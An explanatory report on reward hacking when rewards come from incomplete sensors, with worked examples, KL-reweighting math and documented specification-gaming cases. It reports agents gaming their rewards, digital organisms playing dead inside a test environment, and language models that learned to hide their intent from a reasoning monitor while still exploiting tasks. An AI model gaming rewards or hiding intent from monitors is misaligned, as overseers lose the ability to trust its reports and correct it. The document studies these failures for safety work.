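# Blind spots in reinforcement learning rewards computed from incomplete sensors

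## How rewards are computed from sensors and what they miss

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, called the *reward*, that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. In practice, somebody has to compute the reward, typically from a few sensors, camera views, tests or human judgements, and these cover only part of what the designers care about. Training then favours behaviour that does well on the measured part, and failures can accumulate in the rest.

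In November 2018, a hobbyist writing on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network (a program whose many adjustable numbers are set by training) to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner so that it would learn to drive without collisions. The robot was rewarded for speed and penalized for each press of a bumper sensor. According to the post, it "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back". The post survives as an entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied their stated objective without achieving its purpose.

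That one post is the only source for the case, and it contains no data on collisions in either direction, no training curve, and no name for the learning algorithm. The story appears in several collections, but these are not independent evidence because they draw on one another. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Victoria Krakovna announced the master list, explained that she had gathered it from existing lists, and invited further submissions through a form. The hardware part of the story is sound. In Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, one of the Roomba's designers describes a front bumper with attached switches that activate when the robot runs into something. The case is only a plausible illustration, but it is simple enough to use in explaining the definitions.

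### From state to reward

The *state*, written s, is everything about the agent and its surroundings that could matter, whether or not anything measures it. For the vacuum, it includes the position of every chair leg and whether the robot's back edge is touching one. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for picking actions from the information it has. Training searches for a policy that collects a high total reward.

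Between the state and the reward stands the *sensor map*, h, the function that turns a state into readings z:

z = h(s)

The vacuum's readings might be its speed v and a number b, equal to 1 when the front bumper registers a hit and 0 otherwise. A second function, g, turns the readings into the *measured reward* m, the number the agent trains on:

m = g(z), for instance m = v − c·b, where c is the penalty for a hit

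The *true reward* r is the value the designers would assign if they saw the whole state:

r = R(s)

Training raises M(π), the expected total of m over a run under policy π, but the designers want a high T(π), the expected total of r. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) makes the same distinction for agents trained on human judgements. It uses one function to map states to what the human evaluator sees, and a separate quantity to measure how good the behaviour looks from those observations.

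To illustrate how the two totals differ, using invented numbers, suppose that full speed earns 1 point per second, each collision subtracts 10 points, and fast driving causes three glancing collisions a minute in either direction.

| Policy | Speed points per minute | Collisions per minute | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 60 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Careful, forwards | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
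| Fast, backwards | 60 | 3 | 60 | 30 |

*Aliased states* are different states that produce the same readings, h(s) = h(s′), and so get the same measured reward. Most aliasing is harmless because the difference between the states doesn't affect true reward, as with the colour of a sofa in a room the robot is vacuuming. A *blind spot* is a set of aliased states whose true rewards differ, such as reversing across open floor and reversing while scraping a chair leg. The speed reading would reveal a rear collision that stopped the robot, but not a scrape. An *exploit* is behaviour that uses a blind spot to raise measured reward while true reward falls or fails to rise. For example, reversing at full speed earns 12 more points of measured reward than careful driving, but 18 fewer points of true reward.

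A blind spot in the measured reward does damage only if the agent can choose between outcomes that the measured and true rewards rank differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the measured reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a measured reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. In this setting, the reward can be hacked exactly when the measured and true rewards rank two sets of rooms in opposite order. If the robot could not reach the bedroom or kitchen, the same incomplete measurement would do no harm.

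### Gaps in space, quantity and time

The vacuum's missing rear bumper is a gap in space, a region that no sensor covers. Similarly, a city that cannot afford to monitor speeds everywhere might monitor only its highways. A traffic controller trained on those readings can push congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues (2022) use this example in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to illustrate what they call a scope error. They built nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents by the true reward. The reward that monitored velocity only near a merge produced a misaligned agent.

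Sensors can cover the whole environment and still miss a variable. The vacuum's reward has no term for dirt, so the vacuum gets as much reward for laps of a clean hallway as for laps of a filthy one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward, is unavoidable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. The argument builds on a 1991 result in economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who proved that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. Since the mechanism is competition for effort, one would expect the problem to be worst where the unmeasured work takes time away from the measured work, and slight where doing the measured work also gets the unmeasured work done.

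Sensors that measure only at certain moments miss what happens in between. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a 2013 experiment in which simulated creatures evolved to push through the floor between two time steps of the physics simulation, before it checked for collisions. The force that threw them back out gave them free energy. The gap was in the simulator rather than the scoring, but a reward sampled at intervals has the same weakness. The extreme case is a reward that scores only the last frame. A robot scored on a photograph of the finished table can drop the plates on the floor first without losing reward, as long as none breaks.

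Which of these gaps exist depends on the sensor. *Problem and Setup* describes another hobby project that also trained a robot to avoid obstacles, but it detected collisions with an accelerometer, which can register a jolt from any side. The robot drove at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second and the agent controlled only the steering, so the agent could not have chosen to reverse. The accelerometer could presumably still miss a soft enough contact.

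### What the agent observes and what the grader observes

The agent and the grader, meaning whatever program or person computes the reward, each have their own observations. The literature on "partial observability" mostly concerns the agent's. In the standard definition, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the agent receives the output of an observation function instead of the state, and its policy chooses actions from the latest observation or from the history of observations and actions. The reward still depends on the state itself. *SoK* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, uses "blind spots" for weaknesses in a policy whose agent could not observe enough. In this report, blind spots are always the grader's.

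A reward can be computed from more information than the agent receives, or from less. In *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025), the agent is a simulated person who receives information only about people within a set radius, while the reward is computed from the global state. The agent's limited view therefore does not create a blind spot in the reward. Agents with a limited radius earned more on average than one trained with full visibility.

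Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set out the opposite arrangement. Their agent observes the full state, and the evaluator scores a partial observation of the run. They define the evaluation error of a policy as its measured total minus its true total, which in the notation above is

E(π) = M(π) − T(π)

Let π₁ be the best policy by measured reward and π₂ the best by true reward. Because π₁ scores at least as well as π₂ on the measured reward, rearranging the terms gives a result that Li and colleagues credit to Lang and colleagues:

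E(π₁) − E(π₂) ≥ T(π₂) − T(π₁)

A worse policy can get the highest score only if the grader overrates it, relative to the better policy, by at least the difference in their true rewards. In the invented vacuum example, the error in favour of reversing is 30 and the true loss is 18. This condition follows from arithmetic and doesn't show how easily training finds such a policy.

The vacuum could exploit its missing rear bumper without any sensor on its back, because reversing everywhere increased its reward on average. An agent with information that its reward sensors don't capture can exploit their blind spots more selectively. A vacuum with a camera could drive forwards through open space and turn its back only when it was about to collide, which would be harder to notice. The agent doesn't have to intend this, since training reinforces any link between what it observes and what increases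 its reward. Such a link could also involve the measuring device itself, as with the robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

The agent and its grader may also share a sensor. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore closes its eyes. They add that there is always a reward, based only on actions and observations, that is equivalent to optimising the true objective. For the vacuum, this reward would subtract points for reversing according to the number of unseen collisions expected, given everything recorded so far, and would not require a new bumper. But such rewards often involve complicated long-term dependencies, and Amodei and colleagues consider them prohibitively hard to use in practice.

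### Faults that resemble blind spots

Sensor noise makes one state produce different readings at different times. If the vacuum's front switch sticks once in ten hits, about 90% of front collisions still register, and a policy that causes more of them still scores worse on average. Rear collisions never register, so averaging can't recover them. Lang and colleagues allow for noise by giving each state a probability for every possible observation, so aliased states are those with identical probabilities. States that look alike at one moment may still be distinguishable from a sequence of readings, and observability theory has a formal test for when they are.

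A reward can also be wrong because it weights its inputs incorrectly, even when everything relevant reaches the grader. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, but the measured reward gets their relative importance wrong. The same can happen in the three-room house. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the reward counts them equally, the robot will choose the attic and bedroom (together worth 2.5) over the kitchen (worth 3), even though a sensor covers every room.

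In a *readout failure*, the readings contain the needed information but the reward computation ignores it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent learned to flip the block over, which raises that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. In a simulation that already records the position and orientation of both blocks, adding those conditions takes a few lines of code and no new sensor. If a careful person with only the readings could have scored the behaviour correctly, the repair belongs in g. Otherwise, rewriting g can at best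 penalize the expected harm, and telling the states apart requires a change to h.

### Closed and relocated gaps

Suppose the hobbyist now fits a second bumper to the back of the robot. The old policy of driving backwards scores badly with the new sensor, but this doesn't show that the new reward works, because the robot learned that policy from the old reward. The hobbyist has to retrain the robot to find out what policy the new reward produces.

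The retrained robot may steer around the furniture, so that measured and true reward agree again (a *closed gap*). Or it may learn to scrape along chair legs with its flank, where neither bumper reaches, replacing the known exploit with a new one (a *relocated gap*). The old exploit may also survive if the penalty is too small. A robot that scrapes can earn the same measured reward as one that steers, so the training score can't be used to tell them apart. Doing so requires a *held-out measurement*, which is never used in training and is kept to check what the agent really does, such as an overhead camera and a person counting contacts.

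*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a 2001 study of digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolve, in which fast replication twice shifted to where a test missed it. A researcher wanted to limit how fast the organisms replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and play dead there. He then randomised the test's inputs to make the environment harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. This was evolution, not reinforcement learning, but selection acted on a measurement in the same way. Both fixes would have looked successful inside the test environment, and replication outside it served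 as the held-out measurement.

A held-out measurement stops being useful as a check once it becomes part of the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on language models that write out their reasoning before acting on coding tasks. Monitoring that reasoning caught reward hacking better than monitoring actions alone. Once the monitor was used in training, models could learn to keep exploiting the environment while leaving their intent out of the written reasoning. A measurement kept out of the reward can also have blind spots. The overhead camera does not cover the space under the table, so a finding that the gap has closed applies only to collisions visible to the camera and to the training done so far.

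## Why training moves behaviour into unmeasured states

Training doesn't reduce harm in a blind spot, because the harm doesn't lower the agent's reward (*indifference*). Training can also increase the harm if the unmeasured route earns more measured reward than the alternatives, because the agent then learns to take that route more often (*attraction*).

We can separate the two with a new set of invented numbers for the vacuum. Driving fast earns 1 point per second and causes 0.3 collisions per second, each doing 5 points of harm. Driving slowly earns 0.2 points per second and causes no collisions. The true reward for driving fast in either direction is therefore 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 points per second.

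| Policy | True reward | Measured, no bumper | Measured, front bumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, forwards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast, forwards | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fast, backwards | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Without a bumper, the robot learns to drive fast, and its direction doesn't affect the reward. Adding a front bumper that registers every hit lowers the reward for driving forward fast, so reversing now earns 0.8 points more than anything else. The robot still collides 0.3 times per second, as it did without the bumper, but now always with its back.

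Indifference can also make harm grow, if the harm tends to accompany something that earns reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(x) be the amount of some trait in a run x, such as its number of collisions, and let ω(x) be the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that run. Since probabilities must still sum to 1, ω averages 1 over the old policy's runs. The average amount of the trait then changes by

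E[ω·s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

If collisions are unrelated to what training reinforces, the covariance is zero and their average stays the same. The vacuum without a bumper collides more when it moves faster, and speed earns reward, so collisions increase even though the reward doesn't include them.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for answering correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing had often coincided with being right, although the reward contained no term for agreement.

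### How much detection is enough

Suppose the hobbyist adds a rear bumper that registers each rear collision with probability c. Reversing fast now has an expected measured reward of

1 − 0.3 × 5 × c = 1 − 1.5c

per second. This beats slow driving as long as 1 − 1.5c > 0.2, which means that c is below 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. A fairly poor bumper is therefore enough to remove the exploit, but a slightly worse one achieves nothing. At c = 0.5, reversing still earns 0.25, so the best policy by measured reward causes as many collisions as before. The only visible change is a lower training score.

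The threshold depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the sensor. Doubling the penalty to 10 points per registered hit halves the threshold to about 0.27. A designer who knows c can instead deduct 5/c points per registered hit, which makes the expected measured reward equal to the true one. However, this makes the reward noisier, because rare large penalties take more runs to average out.

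### Random misses and gaps the agent can aim for

This calculation assumes that every rear collision has the same chance of registering. Suppose instead that the bumper detects every collision along 90% of the robot's back edge and none along the other 10%. If collisions land at random points along the edge, then c = 0.9, reversing earns −0.35 points per second, and slow driving earns more. But a robot that can steer every collision onto the undetected 10% earns 1 point per second, exactly as if it had no rear bumper.

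Reversing can raise the robot's reward even if its aim is imperfect. If the robot places a share a of its rear collisions on the bare strip and the rest land at random, the chance of detection falls to 0.9(1 − a), and reversing raises its reward once a exceeds about 0.41. If its aim is perfect, a higher penalty doesn't help because no rear collisions are detected. The figure of 90% coverage is correct, but it gives the chance of detection only when collisions land at random, and training can change where they land. Moving the bare strip at random between runs would restore the threshold, provided that the robot couldn't tell where the strip was.

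The best evidence for this distinction comes from language models trained on answers that a *verifier*, an automatic checker, marks right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. An error is random if, among right answers or among wrong ones, its probability doesn't depend on anything in the answer. Let FP be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and FN the probability that it rejects a right one. A wrong answer then earns FP on average and a right answer earns 1 − FN, so the advantage of being right is

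J = 1 − FP − FN

Random errors shrink this advantage but don't reverse it as long as J stays positive. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But other factors matter too, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

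Errors that a model can trigger have had much worse effects. In controlled arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it because the advantage was too small, a threshold similar to the one in the vacuum example.

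*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the study behind these arithmetic results, also shows how an average error rate can mislead. In one experiment, the verifier accepted wrong numbers within an interval around the correct answer. A second verifier used an interval half as wide, all on one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced worse models, apparently because it consistently pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

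### How training reweights behaviour

The threshold treats training as a contest that the highest-scoring policy wins outright. Much current training is gentler. It starts from a policy π₀ that already behaves reasonably, learned from text or from demonstrations, and penalises departures from it. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

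The sum is over all possible runs x. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on runs that were rare under the old one. A policy that always does what π₀ did 10% of the time has a KL of log 10, about 2.3. If π₀ did it 1% of the time, the KL is about 4.6.

Training then maximises expected measured reward minus β times the KL, where β sets the price of departure:

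Σ π(x) m(x) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here m(x) is the total measured reward of run x. The best policy has a simple form. Define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(m(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives m(x) = β log[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*, where the divergence is zero. So the optimal policy gives each run a probability proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its measured reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating on evidence, with π₀ as the prior. That paper works with whole texts, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that pass through a sequence of states.

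Indifference and attraction both appear in the ratio of two runs:

π*(x)/π*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] × exp((m(x) − m(y))/β)

If runs x and y produce the same readings, the exponential equals 1, so training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however much their true rewards differ. If x gets a higher computed reward than y, the ratio grows exponentially with the difference.

Suppose that a robot's runs start as 20% successes, 10% exploits and 70% other failures, and that the measured rewards are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20. With 1/β = 5, the three weights are

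- success: 0.20 × exp(3.25) ≈ 5.16
- exploit: 0.10 × exp(3.00) ≈ 2.01
- other failure: 0.70 × exp(1.00) ≈ 1.90

Dividing by their sum gives about 57% successes, 22% exploits and 21% other failures. The share of exploits has more than doubled, even though the reward ranks them below successes, because both have replaced low-scoring failures. A designer who tracked only the success rate would see it nearly triple and miss the rise in exploits.

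The table below shows the same robot under stronger optimisation and compares it with a robot whose exploit earns 0.70, slightly more than a success earns. Each cell gives the percentages of successes, exploits and other failures.

| 1/β | Exploit earns 0.60 | Exploit earns 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 20 / 10 / 70 | 20 / 10 / 70 |
| 5 | 57 / 22 / 21 | 50 / 32 / 18 |
| 20 | 84 / 16 / 0 | 42 / 58 / 0 |
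| 50 | 96 / 4 / 0 | 14 / 86 / 0 |

At 1/β = 5 the two robots look similar. Success has risen in both, and you can't tell from that rise that further optimisation will nearly eliminate the exploit in one robot but remove most of the successes in the other.

An outcome with a fixed measured reward becomes more likely as 1/β increases, as long as that reward exceeds the current policy's average. In the example, the average starts at 0.33, so an exploit worth 0.60 becomes more likely at first, then less likely once successes have pulled the average above 0.60. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on robots in *CRITICHACK* and refined it by averaging only over the runs that the outcome can replace. If a robot's only choice is which of two blocks to pick up, picking the wrong block becomes more likely only if it outscores picking the right one, and the low-scoring failures don't matter.

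When measured reward varies within an outcome, how common that outcome becomes depends on its average reward under weak optimisation, and increasingly on its highest rewards as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose an exploit usually earns 0.10 but earns 1.00 once in a hundred attempts. Its average is only about 0.11, so it becomes rarer at first. When optimisation is strong enough (β is small enough), the few attempts that score 1.00 outweigh everything else, and the exploit becomes common. A designer who compared only average scores before training would not foresee this.

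The formula describes an idealised optimum that can assign any probability to any run. Training a neural network can't adjust the probability of each run separately, and it usually stops before reaching the optimum. The formula also gives zero probability to anything the starting policy never does, whereas real training can discover new behaviour. Luo and colleagues therefore treat it as only a first-order description of training that changes the whole network. An agent trained from scratch, like the vacuum, has no sensible starting policy to stay close to. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring runs. This brings back the winner-takes-all threshold.

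### General results on incomplete rewards

The economic model behind the idea of competition for effort also shows how strongly to reward the measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost. One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills, while nobody can measure their higher-order thinking. If the tests contain no random error, the best bonus per unit of measured result is

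B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which either task gets harder as the worker does more of the other. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus is 0.4 when the tasks compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.6, and 1.6 when they support each other and the ratio is −0.6. If the worker dislikes risk, random error in the tests lowers the best bonus in both cases.

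Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and competes directly for the worker's attention, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. That assumption fails for a reinforcement learning agent trained from scratch, which would learn nothing from a constant reward. An agent that starts from a competent policy is more like the worker, and a large β then acts like a small bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers use restrictions instead of incentives when performance is hard to measure. For the vacuum, disabling reverse gear would prevent it from exploiting the blind spot behind it, and no new sensor would be needed.

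*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* proves that reward hacking is unavoidable, but the proof assumes that each quality of the result depends only on the effort spent on that quality. That assumption excludes tasks that support each other, where the economic model recommends a larger bonus. The theorem also gives only the direction of the distortion, not its size. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent is driven half by the evaluation and half by the designers' real aims. If the evaluation covers only one quality, at its true weight, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20. An even split would be best, but the uneven one lowers the total value by only about 5%.

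*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss becomes large. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, and the agent's reward depends on fewer than L of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher.

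Their example is a system that recommends online content. It affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Optimising a reward based only on revenue and engagement first moves it to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to its maximum of 20. Further optimisation of the same reward moves it to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers the total to 14.1, below where it started.

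The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach it must form a bounded set, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough eventually becomes impossible or not worth the cost. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. A vacuum that ignores dirt fails the second condition because the worst it can do about dirt is leave the house uncleaned.

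*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* extends the test from the three-room house to policies in general, without assuming shared resources. It calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank any two policies in opposite order. If the measured reward for that house now counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, with each room still worth 1, the omission is harmless for a robot that picks a fixed set of rooms, because no two choices are ranked in opposite order. This changes if the robot can also act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true reward of 1.5 and a measured reward of 0.5. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

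Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a measured reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If the two sets of weights, as vectors, point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one total and lowers the other. Such a change still exists when the agent is restricted to policies that score almost as well as the best one.

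With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable reward exists as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem.

These theorems prove that a bad direction exists, but not that training will follow it. The definition counts any reversal, even one involving a policy with high true reward and low measured reward that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict, noting that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more practical definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only measured rewards that correlate with true reward under a reference policy. Under this definition, hacking occurs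 when the policy with the highest measured reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Driving in reverse counts as hacking if the reference policy is slow driving, assuming the correlation holds.

### When a partial measurement is harmless

Incomplete rewards often work, and the same results help to explain why. In the simplest case, the cleaning robot can't reach the unmeasured rooms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show more generally that if the missing attributes stay fixed and the reward values the others correctly, every gain in measured reward is an equal gain in true reward. These conditions are hard to guarantee without a complete list of the missing attributes.

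A reward can also be safe for a while if it covers what currently matters most. In the content example, a unit of resources adds the most value when spent on the scarcest attributes. Revenue and engagement start out scarcest, so rewarding them helps until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who then stopped, or changed which attributes the reward covered, would avoid the decline. The guarantee requires the agent to change only a little between reviews and never to reduce an attribute missing from the reward without using the freed resources. It also requires the designer to see the whole state at each review, which a blind spot prevents.

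Improving measured behaviour may also improve unmeasured behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, four of the nine flawed rewards did not lower the true reward. One of the four trained a plane in a video game to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so the score rose. Some agents, however, exploited the reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

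Finally, a gap may offer nothing the agent can learn to reproduce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that this inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out tests unchanged, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. Applied to each program separately, the reweighting formula would predict growth, because a wrong program that passes scores higher than one that fails. A plausible explanation is that the accepted mistakes had little in common from task to task, unlike the word "python", which worked on every question. Training would then have had no general habit to reinforce.

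## Documented exploits of hand-coded sensor rewards

Most recorded exploits of hand-coded rewards happened in simulation. A programmer can read the position and speed of every object in a simulator, but still has to choose the few that the reward uses. When an agent exploits a bad choice, the fault is therefore usually a readout failure, meaning the simulator had the relevant information but the reward didn't use it. A physical robot with sensors for only those few quantities would have the same blind spot.

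### Rewards that track the wrong point

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it. The program counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, because they assumed that only a held brick could be that high. While designing the reward, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected it by flipping the brick over.

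Popov and colleagues mention this failure in one clause and show it in a video clip. They don't report how many agents did it or how they corrected the reward. Their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, so the flip can't have been common by then. In a later retelling, Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face in a stacking task, whereas Popov and colleagues place the error in the grasping reward. Either way, the brick's orientation was available, even to the agent. The same video shows another failure, unrelated to measurement, in which the arm kept holding the brick because stacking it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

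Peter Krcah's simulated creatures exploited two successive measures of jump height. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how he bred creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower can't raise. Some of the new creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air.

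The new score removed the towers but created the pole-vaulters, so this is a relocated gap. Neither score measured whether the whole body had left the ground. Krcah could have measured the height of the body's lowest point at each moment and used the highest value from the run as the score. A tower would then score zero, and a pole-vaulter would earn credit only while all of it was airborne. Lehman and colleagues, who include Krcah, give a first-hand account but don't report a further repair or how many runs ended this way.

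Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg and logged the height of its foot. During training, the logged height was 61–69% of the target, but the robot did not lift the foot when Bora switched off the random noise that training adds to its actions. The noise had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried just over half of the robot's weight. Bora then counted height only while the force on the foot was below 1 newton.

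### Rewards without a reference or a direction

In 2018, a user named Chopra reported a fault in a simulated task in which a robot arm must slide a block to a target position on a table. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the arm reached the goal by moving the table. The Farama Foundation, which publishes the current version of the task, defines success as having the block within 5 cm of the target. If the target is a fixed point in the room, a block that the table carries there meets this definition.

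Measuring the block's position relative to the table would stop this, but the arm could then hold the block still and push the table along under it. The reward would need both positions, or the designers could fix the table in place. The simulator records the table's position, so this too is a readout failure, but a physical version with a tracker only on the block would have a blind spot. The evidence is thin because the list has only one sentence and a link to the bug report, with no video, success rate or repair.

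*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a rarer case on real hardware, a line-following Lego robot that ran a learning algorithm called Sarsa on board. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the track. Instead of following the track around a curve, it learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. Presumably each turn moved it slightly backwards, so it could reverse without having a reverse action.

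The robot can be on the track while moving in either direction. A reward for progress along the track would have removed the exploit, but computing progress requires position, which the sensor reading doesn't include. A proper fix would need a new sensor, such as a wheel counter, or a turning action that doesn't move the robot backwards. Vamplew submitted the case to the list himself, so the account is first-hand, but the entry is again a single sentence with no data or fix.

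In *Autonomous Control of a Line Follower Robot Using a Q-Learning Controller* (2020), the reward for a simulated robot combines wheel speed with the robot's angular error from the line. The robot would score just as well on both if it drove forwards around the track the wrong way. The program therefore ends the episode when the robot turns and follows the track in the opposite direction. It can detect this because the robot's route is available in the simulation.

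A reward can also lose the direction in its arithmetic. Let Φ(s) measure progress, for example as minus the distance to a goal. If the reward at each step is the change in Φ, then the total over a run is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If a program rewards increases in progress towards a goal and subtracts equally for decreases, a loop that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall. If it counts only the increases, every loop that approaches the goal and leaves again earns reward. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that learned to circle the goal when its designers rewarded progress towards it and didn't penalise moving away.

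In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark in which a team of agents fights another army, agents earned extra reward by letting enemy units regain their shields and then damaging them again. The reward counted damage to an enemy's health or shields but didn't subtract the shield points that some units regain over time. Subtracting every recovered point would have limited the reward from each unit to its initial health and shields. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a first-hand account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, and adds that after a patch removed the exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

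### Gaps between time steps

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved simulated soft robots made of cells. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Longer time steps also meant longer gaps between collision checks, during which a robot could sink into the floor. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the force that pushed them back out of the floor gave them free energy, making them vibrate and drift quickly across it.

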